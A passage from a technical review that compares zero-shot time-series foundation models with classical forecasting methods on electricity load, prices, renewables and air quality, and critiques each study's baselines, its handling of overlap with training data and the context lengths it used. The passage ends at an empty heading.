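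They first split the series into regular waves of different frequencies, using a Fourier transform, and compute the share $p_k$ of the total variation that belongs to each wave. With $m$ frequencies, the entropy and the resulting forecastability index are:

$$\mathcal{H} = -(p_1 \log p_1 + p_2 \log p_2 + \dots + p_m \log p_m)$$

$$\phi = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{H}}{\log m}$$

If one wave accounts for all the variation, the entropy is zero and $\phi = 1$. If every wave has an equal share, as in pure noise, the entropy is at its maximum, $\log m$, and $\phi = 0$. For example, if four frequencies have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94, the maximum is 1.39, and $\phi$ is 0.32.

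Across the 54 series, $\phi$ had a correlation of 0.80 with the accuracy of Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 when both used covariates, where accuracy is 1 minus the NRMSE, with a floor of zero. Both $\phi$ and accuracy were high for national load and district heating. Both were low for single households and for balancing services, the reserves that operators use to correct sudden mismatches between supply and demand. The correlation was almost identical for the two models, although one is a transformer and the other a recurrent network, so it appears to reflect the data more than the models' design.

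A planner can use the index $\phi$ to judge how large the errors are likely to be, but not to choose a method. A series with a perfectly regular daily cycle has a $\phi$ near 1, and even seasonal naive forecasts it almost perfectly. The index does not indicate how much a neural network would improve the forecasts.

Adding series together has a similar effect to a higher $\phi$. When Obermeier and colleagues summed growing numbers of households, industrial sites or charging stations, the error of both models fell steadily. A longer history also reduced the error, up to about 2,000 steps (three weeks of 15-minute data).

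### National load

Foundation models should forecast national electricity load well, since nearly every training corpus contains many series with daily and weekly cycles. Any classical method that represents those cycles should also do well, so the comparison depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, used 17 months of hourly data from Poland's national grid. They chose recent data, from 2024 and 2025, because the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They measured error with sMAPE, one of the two measures used for the M4 rankings. For forecasts of the next 12 hours, Chronos-2, TiRex and Sundial (a foundation model that generates many sample forecasts) had errors of 3.92% to 3.95%, against 14% for ARIMA. For forecasts of the next 28 days, the errors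 were 6.4% for Chronos-2, 6.6% for Moirai 2.0 and 19% for ARIMA.

These gaps are much larger than those on retail data, but the baselines were very weak. The ARIMA model had a fixed order that was not selected automatically for the Polish data. The other two statistical baselines were the plain average of the recent past and a random walk with drift, which continues from the last value along a straight line. Michael and colleagues did not run seasonal naive. At 12 hours, the plain average had an error of 13%, slightly lower than ARIMA's. An average gives the same forecast for 3 a.m. and 6 p.m., so an ARIMA model that does no better has evidently captured little of the daily cycle. Most of the difference between 14% and 3.9% probably comes from modelling that cycle, which seasonal naive captures without fitting any parameters.

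*Benchmarking Foundation Models for Times-Series Forecasting* (2025), from a Swiss research group, is a more direct test because it includes AutoARIMA, exponential smoothing and seasonal naive. It covers three electricity datasets. Each forecast uses the previous 512 values to predict the next 96, which span four days in hourly data and one day in 15-minute data. The scores below are total absolute error divided by total consumption. TiDE is a small neural network that the group trained on each dataset.

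| Data | Seasonal naive | AutoARIMA | Exponential smoothing | TiDE | Moirai (large) | TimesFM 2.0 | Chronos-Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish national load, hourly | 0.195 | 0.132 | 0.222 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.071 | 0.051 |
| Zurich consumption, 15-minute | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.242 | 0.055 | 0.180 | 0.077 | 0.044 |
| Eight campus buildings, hourly | 0.418 | 0.445 | 0.361 | 0.324 | 0.242 | 0.234 | 0.229 |

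Chronos-Bolt's error is 61% lower than AutoARIMA's on Spanish load and 76% lower on Zurich consumption. However, the Spanish result is not a test on unseen data. The series runs from 2015 to 2018, and Obermeier and colleagues trace a subset of LOTSA, Moirai's training corpus, to Spanish grid data from the same years. Chronos's training data also included a Spanish energy and weather dataset.

The seasonal naive scores look wrong too. The error of about 20% on national load is higher than the plain average's error on the Polish grid, although the countries and horizons differ. The group does not state the seasonal period it used, but it may have been 1, as for the daily series in Chronos's test sets, which would have hurt AutoARIMA too. The campus data are the cleanest of the three because they are private. On these data, Chronos-Bolt's error is 36% lower than that of exponential smoothing,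 the best classical method.

A Norwegian study of carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of electricity on a grid, uses a better-specified seasonal baseline. In *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, Nicolaysen (2026) fixed the comparison in advance and forecast 96 hours ahead for nine Nordic price zones. Chronos-2 and two of Mistral's Timestral models each beat an existing system, which uses ARIMA with seasonal terms, in all nine zones. On average, their percentage errors were 0.95 to 1.35 points lower than those of the two baselines, seasonal ARIMA and a boosted-tree model. This gain is modest compared with the Polish result, and Nicolaysen does not rule out that the models trained on some of the 2025 test data.

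### Intervals at long horizons

Operators also need to know how far load could depart from the forecast to decide how much reserve capacity to hold. Michael and colleagues checked the 80% intervals on the Polish grid by measuring how far the share of outcomes outside them was from the expected 20%.

TiRex was the most reliable, with a gap of 1 to 4 percentage points in every setting. Chronos-2 improved with more context. For forecasts 24 hours ahead, extending the context from five days to 26 reduced its gap from 17 points to 4 and its sMAPE from 6.7% to 4.4%. Sundial was overconfident at every context length. Its 80% intervals contained only about 35% of outcomes, a gap of about 45 points. PatchTST, a small transformer that Michael and colleagues trained on the Polish data, was equally overconfident.

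Moirai 2.0 was almost perfectly calibrated at 12 hours, but its calibration worsened at longer horizons. The average distance by which outcomes fell outside its intervals rose from 109 to 479, in the units of the load data. Michael and colleagues attribute this to long chains of appended forecasts, which suggests that feeding back all nine quantiles, as Moirai 2.0 does, works less well over hundreds of steps. Chronos-2 and TiRex can forecast 28 days of hourly load without such a chain.

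The same contrast was sharper on vehicle counts recorded every second at a Romanian road junction. At 1,800 steps, the 80% intervals of TimesFM contained about 7% of outcomes and those of Moirai 2.0 about 24%, while the coverage of Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed within 6 percentage points of 80%. The 28-day Polish results come from a single series with only about 17 separate test windows, so small differences between models there mean little.

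### Weather covariates for solar and wind

Two days with the same solar output can be followed by very different ones, depending on whether the next day is sunny or cloudy. The sensible forecast from past output alone is somewhere between the two, and will often be wrong for either. A weather forecast can remove this limit because it adds information about the next day's cloud, which more training data does not.

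In FETS, weather covariates cut Chronos-2's median error on wind and solar output by 38%, from 0.562 to 0.347, and TiRex-2's from 0.558 to 0.334. XGBoost with weather data had an error of 0.508, lower than Chronos-2's when it used only past output but clearly higher than Chronos-2's with weather data. On this kind of series, access to a weather forecast matters more than the choice between a tree model and a foundation model.

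For most series, Obermeier and colleagues used archived weather forecasts issued at least nine hours before the forecast origin rather than observed weather, so the test used weather information that a forecaster would realistically have.

Covariates did not always help. They left household forecasts unchanged and raised TiRex-2's error on load from 0.043 to 0.058. TimesFM 2.5 handles covariates through a separate regression. With them, its error fell from 0.566 to 0.412 on wind and solar but rose from 0.037 to 0.106 on load.

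Some public data could overstate the value of weather covariates. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (Za'ter and Hodge, 2026) compared five foundation models, including TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and Moirai, with neural networks trained on solar, wind and load data for the Texas grid. The solar and wind "actuals" in this dataset were calculated from weather records, so a model that receives the same weather variables has an easier task than it would with the metered output of real plants. The study has no classical baselines.

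An inaccurate covariate can also make a forecast worse. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) forecasts the next day's load for three North American power systems, with random noise added to the future covariates. The results for one system, an anonymous utility, are the easiest to interpret because temperature was its only outside covariate. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error. One unit of noise has the same standard deviation as the errors of a simple ARIMA forecast of temperature.

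| Future temperature | Chronos-2, zero-shot | TimesNet, trained on the utility's data |
|---|---|---|
| Not available | 2.86% | 3.14% |
| Known exactly | 2.31% | 2.24% |
| With one unit of noise | 2.62% | 2.47% |
| With five units of noise | 5.47% | 5.33% |

Exact future temperatures reduced Chronos-2's error by about a fifth, but moderate noise removed over half of that gain. With heavy noise, the error was almost twice as high as with no future temperatures. The effect was larger for New England, where the covariates included the operator's estimate of the next day's demand. There, Chronos-2's error rose from 1.92% with exact covariates to 2.80% with one unit of noise, while TimesNet's rose only from 1.91% to 2.19%.

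The design probably exaggerates the problem for Chronos-2. The past temperatures in its context were exact, so the model could infer a close link between temperature and load and then apply it to noisy future temperatures. Obermeier and colleagues avoided this by supplying archived forecasts for the past as well, so the context contained typical forecast errors. Operators using Chronos-2 should do the same.

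Using only past values, Moirai 2.0 had the lowest error for New England of the three models that do not accept covariates, at 3.52%, against 3.91% for TimesFM 2.5 and 4.03% for TiRex. The networks that Kaljevic and colleagues trained themselves had errors of 4.02% to 4.36%. The comparison favours the foundation models, because these networks had only one week of context, while the foundation models ran with whichever context length gave the lowest error. The comparison again omits classical methods.

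### Households and buildings

On noisy load from single homes, the advantage of pretraining is small and depends on how much history a model receives. Meyer, Zapata Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Short-Term Household Electricity Load Forecasting*, tested hourly forecasts for 314 homes in Germany and Britain. They left out well-known public datasets, such as London's smart meters, because several models had trained on them. Their main baselines were transformers trained on the household data, of which PatchTST was the best, and a seasonal average that forecasts each hour as the mean of that hour over the days in the context. These are the mean absolute errors for the next 24 hours, on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1:

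| Method | 1 day of history | 4 days | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Lag-Llama (an early foundation model) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Seasonal average | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

PatchTST has the lowest error with one day of history. With a week, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM have errors 6% lower than PatchTST's and 15% lower than the seasonal average's. The seasonal average also improves a lot with more history, and Meyer and colleagues tested no more than seven days, so averaging over a longer period might have narrowed the gap further. They did not test ARIMA or exponential smoothing.

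Moirai 1.1 did far worse than the seasonal average, with an error of 1.12 at seven days on the three datasets it had not trained on. Its developers had tested it with much longer contexts, so the short history may partly explain the result.

The best models' gains were smallest on a score that allows peaks to be predicted an hour early or late. Meyer and colleagues conclude that foundation models are not suitable for predicting household peaks. The cause is similar to that of zero forecasts for slow-selling products. If an oven might go on at six, seven or eight o'clock, the median for each hour is low, and the forecast contains no peak. A network company worried about overloaded cables would find the upper quantiles more useful.

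Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared a small network trained from scratch with a large pretrained model on two years of daily electricity consumption from one home. The small network, SAMFormer, has 49,500 parameters. The pretrained model, TimesFM 2.0, has 500 million, and they trained it further on data from the same home. With 128 days of context and a horizon of 128 days, SAMFormer had a mean absolute error of 4.28, about 5% lower than TimesFM's 4.49.

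They take this as evidence that a small dedicated model can do better than a large general one. But in their zero-shot results, TiRex had an error of 3.78 with the same context and horizon. If the test days were the same, TiRex beat the dedicated network by 12% without any training on the home. One home is also too few to rank models, and the study has no seasonal naive or other classical baseline.

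The clearest defeat for zero-shot forecasting comes from an office building belonging to Mitsubishi Electric. Park, Germain and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems*, forecast four hours ahead in eight zones of the building, in each of four seasons. They compared the first generation of foundation models with three neural networks trained on the building's own data: N-BEATS, DeepAR and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT). These are the MASE scores for the two energy signals:

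| Model | Lighting and appliances | Heating and cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai, zero-shot | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| TimesFM, zero-shot | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Chronos, zero-shot | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| N-BEATS | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| DeepAR | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| TFT | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Chronos after further training | 0.22 | 0.32 |

On lighting and appliances, the zero-shot errors of Chronos and TimesFM were almost twice those of TFT. On heating and cooling, Chronos was close to TFT, and the scores varied so much between zones and seasons that the difference means little. After further training on the building's data, Chronos had the lowest error on both signals.

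Every model received only 24 hours of context. One day contains each hour only once, so a zero-shot model could not learn the usual daily pattern from it. TFT had learned that pattern from months of training data. The test therefore shows the effect of the missing history, but gives little evidence of how the same models would perform with several weeks of context. Park and colleagues did not test any classical methods.

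### Day-ahead prices

The best-designed comparison with a classical method suited to the data is on electricity prices. Every day at noon, European power exchanges hold an auction that sets a price for each hour of the next day. In *Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, Hornek, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) forecast those 24 prices for every day of 2024 in Austria, Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands.

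Hornek and colleagues' strongest classical baseline was MSTL, which splits a series into a trend, a daily cycle, a weekly cycle and a remainder. It repeats each cycle into the future and forecasts the rest with a simple non-seasonal model. AutoETS and AutoARIMA could have represented only one of the two cycles. They also ran ElasticNet, a linear regression on recent prices that shrinks unhelpful coefficients towards zero. The table gives the mean absolute error in euros per megawatt-hour for the two largest countries.

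| Method | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price at the same hour the day before | 27.82 | 20.36 |
| MSTL | 20.69 | 16.50 |
| ElasticNet | 21.23 | 17.13 |
| Chronos-Bolt (48 million parameters) | 21.52 | 16.02 |
| TimesFM 1.0 (200 million) | 22.36 | 17.25 |
| Moirai (91 million) | 22.67 | 17.59 |
| Chronos (largest version) | 27.72 | 21.55 |
| TimesFM 2.0 (500 million) | 30.88 | 21.41 |

MSTL's error is 4% lower than Chronos-Bolt's in Germany and 3% higher in France. According to the abstract, no foundation model significantly outperformed MSTL, but in the detailed results this version of Chronos-Bolt did so in France. TimesFM 2.0, a newer and larger model, did worse in both countries than using the previous day's prices as the forecast.

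For German electricity prices, Chronos-Bolt was 23% better than using the previous day's prices as the forecast, but no better than MSTL with default settings and only the daily and weekly periods specified.

The design favoured the classical side in one respect. Hornek and colleagues fitted MSTL to twelve weeks of prices but gave the foundation models one week, which contains only one Sunday. Twelve weeks of hourly prices is 2,016 values, which would have fitted into Chronos-Bolt's context of 2,048. With that much history, Chronos-Bolt might have outperformed MSTL.

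No method in the study by Hornek and colleagues had forecasts of load, wind or sun, although these strongly affect prices. The study's results on prices are closer to a tie between specialised and foundation models than to the consistent win for specialised models that Obermeier and colleagues describe. In FETS, covariates lowered Chronos-2's median error on prices from 0.331 to 0.308, compared with 0.462 for XGBoost. FETS does not include MSTL, so neither study shows whether Chronos-2 with covariates would beat MSTL.

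## Comparisons on air quality

Monitoring stations measure air pollutants, usually every hour, and health authorities use next-day forecasts to warn the public. The main pollutants are fine particles (PM2.5, less than 2.5 micrometres across), coarser particles (PM10), nitrogen dioxide, ozone, sulphur dioxide and carbon monoxide. Pooled benchmarks contain few air-quality series, which appear in only two of fev-bench's 100 tasks.

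### What the readings look like

Traffic, heating and sunlight give most pollutants a daily cycle. In *AirQualityBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found daily and seasonal cycles in all six pollutants they studied across 3,720 stations worldwide, with different timing for each pollutant. In *Beyond traditional models*, Rollo, Angelinelli and colleagues (2026) found a clear 24-hour rhythm in PM2.5 in eight of ten cities. In the other two, Calgary and Southampton, the correlation between readings mostly fades as the time between them grows.

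Weather and fires cause pollution episodes that can last for days. In *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events*, Huang, Jiang and Liu (2026) collected 650,091 hourly PM2.5 readings from California stations near wildfires. The median was 9 micrograms per cubic metre and the highest reading was 1,249.

The instruments also introduce gaps and errors. Stations stop reporting for hours or weeks, and some pollutants have far more gaps than others. Instrument noise produces negative readings when concentrations are close to zero, and these made up 2.8% of the California data. Inexpensive sensors also react to humidity and temperature. In Delhi, one such sensor's readings differed from an official station's by 69 micrograms on average.

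### Air Quality Arena

*Air Quality Arena* (Bharadwaj, Gupta and Arjunan, 2026) contains the largest comparison of pretrained models with a classical method. Its dataset has 14,139 hourly series, each for one pollutant at one station, collected from official networks in the United States, India, China, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Mexico between July 2022 and June 2025. Of these series, 8,893 are from China, but the benchmark uses only 200 Chinese stations per pollutant, so the scores come from about 6,400 series.

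Every model received the previous 168 hours and forecast the next 24. The forecast origin moved forward one day at a time through the last two years of the data, giving about 730 origins per series. This is a much stronger design than the single test window for M5. Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the foundation models zero-shot and trained four machine-learning models on the first year, separately for each pollutant and network. They refitted AutoETS to each 168-hour window and required an additive daily cycle, which kept it from choosing a non-seasonal model, as it often does on short histories.

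The table gives the main results relative to the seasonal naive forecast. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is twice the average quantile loss over all quantile levels. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, it equals the absolute error.

| Method | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| VisionTS++ (a pretrained image model that reads series as pictures) | 0.779 | 0.454 |
| TiRex | 0.783 | 0.455 |
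| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.783 | 0.439 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.792 | 0.442 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.793 | 0.465 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.798 | 0.500 |
| PatchTST, trained on each network | 0.830 | 0.463 |
| AutoETS | 0.895 | 0.788 |
| DeepAR, trained on each network | 0.909 | 0.491 |
| LightGBM (decision trees), trained on each network | 0.927 | 0.577 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Kairos (a 2026 foundation model) | 1.012 | 0.643 |

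TiRex's MASE is 13% lower than that of AutoETS, and Chronos-Bolt's is 11% lower. The lead is modest, but TiRex has a lower MASE than AutoETS in all 42 combinations of network and pollutant. For PM2.5 in the United States, TiRex's forecasts are off by 2.9 micrograms on average, AutoETS's by 3.4 and seasonal naive's by 4.0. In India, the errors are 16.3, 19.0 and 21.4.

Kairos does worse than seasonal naive, mainly because of ozone, where its error is 37% higher. Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that Kairos's design needs a context much longer than one week.

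### Why AutoETS does so badly on CRPS

TiRex's lead over AutoETS grows to 42% on CRPS, partly because AutoETS with additive errors assumes a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution around its forecast, whereas pollution readings cannot go below zero and occasionally jump very high.

The mismatch is large for sulphur dioxide in the United States. At the average station, the mean is 2.6 micrograms, the standard deviation is 5.4, and 80% of readings lie between 0.2 and 5.7. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation has an 80% range of −4.3 to 9.5 and gives negative concentrations a 32% probability. AutoETS calculates its intervals from the past week's errors rather than the whole record, but they have the same symmetric shape. The additive model also assumes that errors have the same variance at all times, so one spike during the week widens the intervals for every hour of the next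 day.

A forecaster could easily fix part of this by raising every negative quantile to zero, which can only improve the score because the outcome is never negative. Bharadwaj and colleagues do not mention this correction.

The other cause is that Bharadwaj and colleagues average the scores for the six pollutants within each network before comparing methods, so sulphur dioxide largely determines the American result. For that pollutant in the United States, AutoETS scores 11.4, TiRex 2.2 and seasonal naive 16.1, while most other scores in the benchmark are below 1. The CRPS values appear to be relative to the pollution level, since TiRex scores 0.44 for carbon monoxide in the United States with an average error of only 0.09 milligrams. A relative score can become very large when the level is close to zero.

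Excluding sulphur dioxide reduces TiRex's lead on the pooled CRPS from 42% to 27%. Its median lead across combinations of network and pollutant is 20%, which is probably the best estimate of its lead on a typical series and is still larger than its lead on MASE.

### Differences between countries and pollutants

The next table gives the MASE relative to seasonal naive for each network and each pollutant.

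| Group | TiRex | AutoETS | TiRex's error compared with AutoETS's |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.758 | 0.871 | 13% lower |
| France | 0.764 | 0.881 | 13% lower |
| Germany | 0.767 | 0.881 | 13% lower |
| China | 0.776 | 0.887 | 12% lower |
| United States | 0.778 | 0.907 | 14% lower |
| India | 0.808 | 0.907 | 11% lower |
| Mexico | 0.829 | 0.933 | 11% lower |
| PM2.5 | 0.759 | 0.857 | 11% lower |
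| PM10 | 0.769 | 0.869 | 11% lower |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 0.788 | 0.894 | 12% lower |
| Carbon monoxide | 0.788 | 0.900 | 12% lower |
| Ozone | 0.788 | 0.908 | 13% lower |
| Sulphur dioxide | 0.793 | 0.931 | 15% lower |

TiRex improves on seasonal naive by 24% in the United Kingdom, 19% in India and 17% in Mexico. Its lead over AutoETS is also slightly smaller in India and Mexico. The Mexican figures come from only 75 series, six of them for PM2.5, but Mexico counts as much in the pooled score as the United States, which has more than 1,600 series.

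Bharadwaj and colleagues describe sulphur dioxide and ozone as the hardest pollutants to forecast for every type of model. TiRex's lead over AutoETS is largest on these two. Sulphur dioxide often spikes for a few hours and then drops back, but AutoETS uses exponential smoothing, which treats part of every spike as a lasting change in level and carries it into the next day's forecast.

In India, the trained PatchTST network has a higher MASE than seasonal naive, 1.05 against 1. Bharadwaj and colleagues take this as evidence that Indian pollution is complex, but the errors they report in concentration units suggest a different reason. In those units, PatchTST beats seasonal naive on all six pollutants. For PM10, its forecasts are off by an average of 32.1 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with 41.6 for seasonal naive and 32.3 for TiRex.

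The discrepancy probably comes from the MASE scale. The benchmark calculates it from a single week, so it is close to zero if a faulty sensor reports almost the same value all week. Seasonal naive still has a low MASE in such a week because it repeats the constant value exactly. Bharadwaj and colleagues removed 78 series with extreme scores, 53 of them for sulphur dioxide in the United States, but milder cases would remain.

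When error is measured in concentration units, PatchTST has a lower error than TiRex in 14 of the 42 combinations and is within about 5% of it in nearly all the others. A small network trained on a year of local data is therefore close to the best pretrained models. The pretrained models' practical advantage is that a new station can use them after a week.

### What the design leaves open

The benchmark's only classical methods are AutoETS and seasonal naive, and it includes no combination of classical methods. AutoARIMA is a serious omission because its autoregressive terms can forecast that a pollution episode will fade, while exponential smoothing holds the latest level constant or extends its trend. On GIFT-Eval's daily air-pollution task, AutoARIMA slightly outperformed all the pretrained models.

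The 168-hour context contains seven daily cycles but only one weekly cycle, so no method can tell from it whether Sunday's air was cleaner because traffic was light or because it rained. A longer history would help AutoETS estimate the daily cycle, and most of the foundation models accept much longer contexts. None of the models received weather data, although wind and rain largely determine how long a pollution episode lasts.

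Gaps in the data are a further weakness. Bharadwaj and colleagues kept stations with at least 70% valid readings and no gap longer than two weeks. They filled the gaps by removing the seasonal pattern, interpolating between the readings on either side and adding the pattern back. A two-week gap is longer than the context, so a model may sometimes have received only filled values. This method also gives filled values a regular daily cycle, and those just before a forecast origin can contain information from readings taken after it. Bharadwaj and colleagues do not say whether they excluded filled hours from the scores.

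Xu and colleagues object to such filling in general and keep the gaps in their own benchmark. When they removed the input that marks missing readings from one of their networks, its average error rose from 6.62 to 7.45. They tested neither pretrained nor classical models, but TiRex accepts flags for missing values, so it could have forecast the unfilled records.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also checked whether the foundation models had trained on the same stations. In the public training corpora, they found overlap only at a few Chinese stations and at stations in London. None of the overlapping records came from the benchmark's three years, and the team considers the effect negligible. The overlap probably comes from the KDD Cup 2018 data, which cover Beijing and London. The check cannot rule out overlap with undisclosed training data. But TiRex's lead over AutoETS is as large in France and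 Germany, where they found no overlap, as in China and the United Kingdom, so training on particular stations is unlikely to explain it.

### Low-cost sensors

Rollo and colleagues tested forecasts for 34 inexpensive PM2.5 sensors in Italy, Spain, Canada, India, Peru and the United Kingdom. They compared TimesFM 2.0 and Granite TTM-R2, a version of IBM's TinyTimeMixer with under a million parameters, with three neural networks trained on each sensor's own data. All the models received temperature, humidity, pressure and wind speed. The results are averages for one sensor per city. $R^2$ is the share of variation that the forecasts explain, and it is negative when they do worse than always predicting the average outcome.

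| Method | Context | Horizon | Mean absolute error | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, further trained | 52 hours | 1 hour | 3.32 | 0.73 |
| TimesFM 2.0, zero-shot | 12 hours | 12 hours | 4.96 | 0.56 |
| Transformer, trained on the sensor | 24 hours | 12 hours | 7.23 | 0.34 |
| ARIMA with weather covariates | not stated | not stated | 23.56 | −1.81 |

TimesFM's error is 31% lower than that of the best trained network. Training Granite further on the sensor's data did not clearly improve on its zero-shot version.

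ARIMA performed too poorly for the result to be informative. An automatic search chose the model's orders, but Rollo and colleagues describe no seasonal terms for the daily cycle. The model may also have forecast the whole test period at once.

At a horizon of one hour, a simpler baseline that copies the input window into the future had a lower mean absolute error than TimesFM, Granite and the trained networks. The two pretrained models largely repeated the latest reading at this horizon, and on many sensors they were significantly worse than the baseline. From 12 hours onward, they consistently beat it. However, copying a 12-hour window uses the 3 a.m. reading to forecast 3 p.m., so this baseline is much weaker than seasonal naive with a period of 24.

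All the reported errors are probably smaller than they would be in use, for two reasons. Rollo and colleagues averaged all their forecasts for each hour, so a "12-hour" score includes forecasts issued only one hour ahead. They also deleted outliers with a rule based on the spread of the middle half of the data. In a series with rare, very high values, such a rule can remove real pollution episodes along with sensor faults.

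Forecasts of a biased sensor's readings are also biased. To predict what an official station would record, Rollo and colleagues either corrected the forecasts with a second network or trained Granite directly on paired readings. Direct training had the lower error in nine of the ten cities. In Delhi, its error was 33.5 micrograms, against 35.6 for the best two-step method.

### Wildfire smoke

Huang and colleagues tested four foundation models on California wildfire data, using 48 hours of context to forecast 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead. The zero-shot models had mean absolute errors of 5.56 to 5.92 micrograms, against 6.44 for repeating the last reading. A bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network trained on other fires, had an error of 5.16. Further training reduced Chronos-2's error to 5.43.

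The gap was wider for extreme readings. Huang and colleagues scored warnings of hazardous air (above 225.5 micrograms) with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed events and false alarms. The LSTM scored 0.63 and the zero-shot models 0.47 to 0.54. For models that produced quantiles, Huang and colleagues used the median as the forecast. As with household peaks, this choice puts the pretrained models at a disadvantage, and a warning system would use an upper quantile instead.

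The trained networks may also have had the unfair advantage of training on some of the hours they later forecast. Huang and colleagues kept each fire's records together, so no fire appeared in both training and test data. But several fires can share the same nearest station, so the same hour could belong to several fires, and 650,091 separate readings became about 1.7 million records. They describe no step that prevented copies of the same reading from appearing in both training and test data. The study does not include AutoETS, ARIMA or seasonal naive, and two days of context would have been very little for any of them.

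## Experiments that vary how much history the classical methods get

Classical methods rely on a single series' history, so they should improve relative to foundation models as that history gets longer. Tan Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, measured how much history classical methods need to match foundation models. Their study also tests the methods on sales, energy and air-quality series under a single protocol.

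### The break-even point

Tan Jerome and Simon used 30 public datasets and set aside 60% of each for training. They fitted seasonal naive, ETS, ARIMA and XGBoost, which they count as a classical method, to 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training data. The pretrained side consisted of two sizes of Chronos-Bolt, three sizes of the first Moirai and Lag-Llama, all zero-shot. The break-even point is the smallest training size at which any classical method beats every pretrained model:

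$$n^{*} = \min\{\, n : \min_c E_c(n) < E_p \,\}$$

Here $E_c(n)$ is the MASE of classical method $c$ fitted to $n$ points, and $E_p$ is the lowest zero-shot MASE among the pretrained models. The 10-minute solar data, for example, have 31,536 training points. A classical method already had the lowest error when fitted to 2% of them, so the break-even point is 630 points, or about four and a half days of output.

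On 16 of the 30 datasets, a pretrained model led at every training size, so there is no break-even point. On six, a classical method took the lead with at most 5% of the data. On the other eight, a classical method needed at least 20% to take the lead. In two of those eight, a pretrained model regained the lead once the classical methods had all the data, so zero-shot forecasts were ahead on 18 datasets at full history.

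These are the results with all the training data for the sales, energy and air-quality series:

| Series | Training points | Best pretrained model | MASE | Best classical method | MASE | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominick's supermarket sales, weekly | 54 | Moirai | 0.227 | ARIMA | 0.232 | Pretrained always ahead |
| Electricity consumption, hourly | 15,782 | Chronos-Bolt | 0.369 | Seasonal naive | 0.454 | Pretrained always ahead |
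| Australian load, half-hourly | 138,441 | Chronos-Bolt | 0.337 | XGBoost | 0.740 | Pretrained always ahead |
| KDD Cup air quality, hourly | 6,538 | Chronos-Bolt | 0.377 | XGBoost | 0.942 | Pretrained always ahead |
| Solar output, 10-minute | 31,536 | Chronos-Bolt | 1.339 | Seasonal naive | 1.133 | Classical ahead early |
| Wind farms, one-minute | 316,224 | Chronos-Bolt | 0.269 | ARIMA | 0.230 | Classical ahead early |

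The best pretrained model has 60% lower error than the best classical method on air quality and 54% lower error on Australian load, but only 2% lower error on supermarket sales. Its error is 17–18% higher on solar and wind.

No classical method was consistently the best. With all the data, ARIMA was the best classical method on 11 datasets, seasonal naive on seven, and ETS and XGBoost on six each. Tan Jerome and Simon conclude that an organisation should compare a pretrained model with several methods that need little compute before adopting it.

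### How the design shapes these results

Tan Jerome and Simon averaged each collection into a single series. Many of Dominick's products sell rarely, but their average is smooth and has no zeros, so the near-tie on sales provides no evidence about individual products. The KDD Cup data come from Beijing and London, and their average doesn't describe the air in either city. Averaging also leaves just one series per dataset, so a different test period could change the winner. The Dominick's result is especially weak because, with only 54 weeks of data, the classical methods could run only at the 100% setting. "Always ahead" therefore refers to a single comparison, which Moirai won by 2%.

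ARIMA and ETS used at most 200 data points and a seasonal period of at most 24. A day has 144 steps in the 10-minute solar data and 48 in the half-hourly Australian load data, so neither method could represent the daily cycle in either dataset. This may explain why seasonal naive was the best classical method on solar. The limits probably also exaggerate Chronos-Bolt's lead on Australian load, since 200 half-hourly values cover only about four days. Thirteen of the datasets have more than 10,000 training points, so even 2% of their training data exceeds the 200-point limit. On those datasets, ARIMA and ETS received the same amount of data at every setting, so the experiment varied the history only for XGBoost.

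The pretrained models, by contrast, received the full history as context at every setting. A company with only four days of data could give a pretrained model only those four days. Context makes a large difference, as Michael and colleagues found for Chronos-2 on the Polish grid. Park and colleagues found that zero-shot errors in an office building were much higher with 48 hours of context or less and fell steadily as context increased to five working days. The break-even study therefore overstates how much history the classical methods need to catch up. Its six early classical wins are more convincing because the classical methods had far less data than the pretrained models.

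The comparison also picks the best of six pretrained models and the best of four classical ones after seeing the test errors. *The Complexity Router* (Soni, Guduguntla and Das, 2026) measured the effect of such hindsight on daily series from the M4 competition, where choosing the better of two pretrained models for each series lowered the MASE from 1.206 to 1.065. A forecaster cannot make that choice in advance. Tan Jerome and Simon acknowledge that an organisation committed to one family of models would usually reach break-even earlier.

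The study does not test TimesFM, TiRex, Chronos-2 or any combination of classical methods. The classical win on solar in particular may not hold against newer models, because TiRex had a much lower error than Chronos-Bolt on GIFT-Eval's hourly solar data at the 30-day horizon.

### Predicting which side will win

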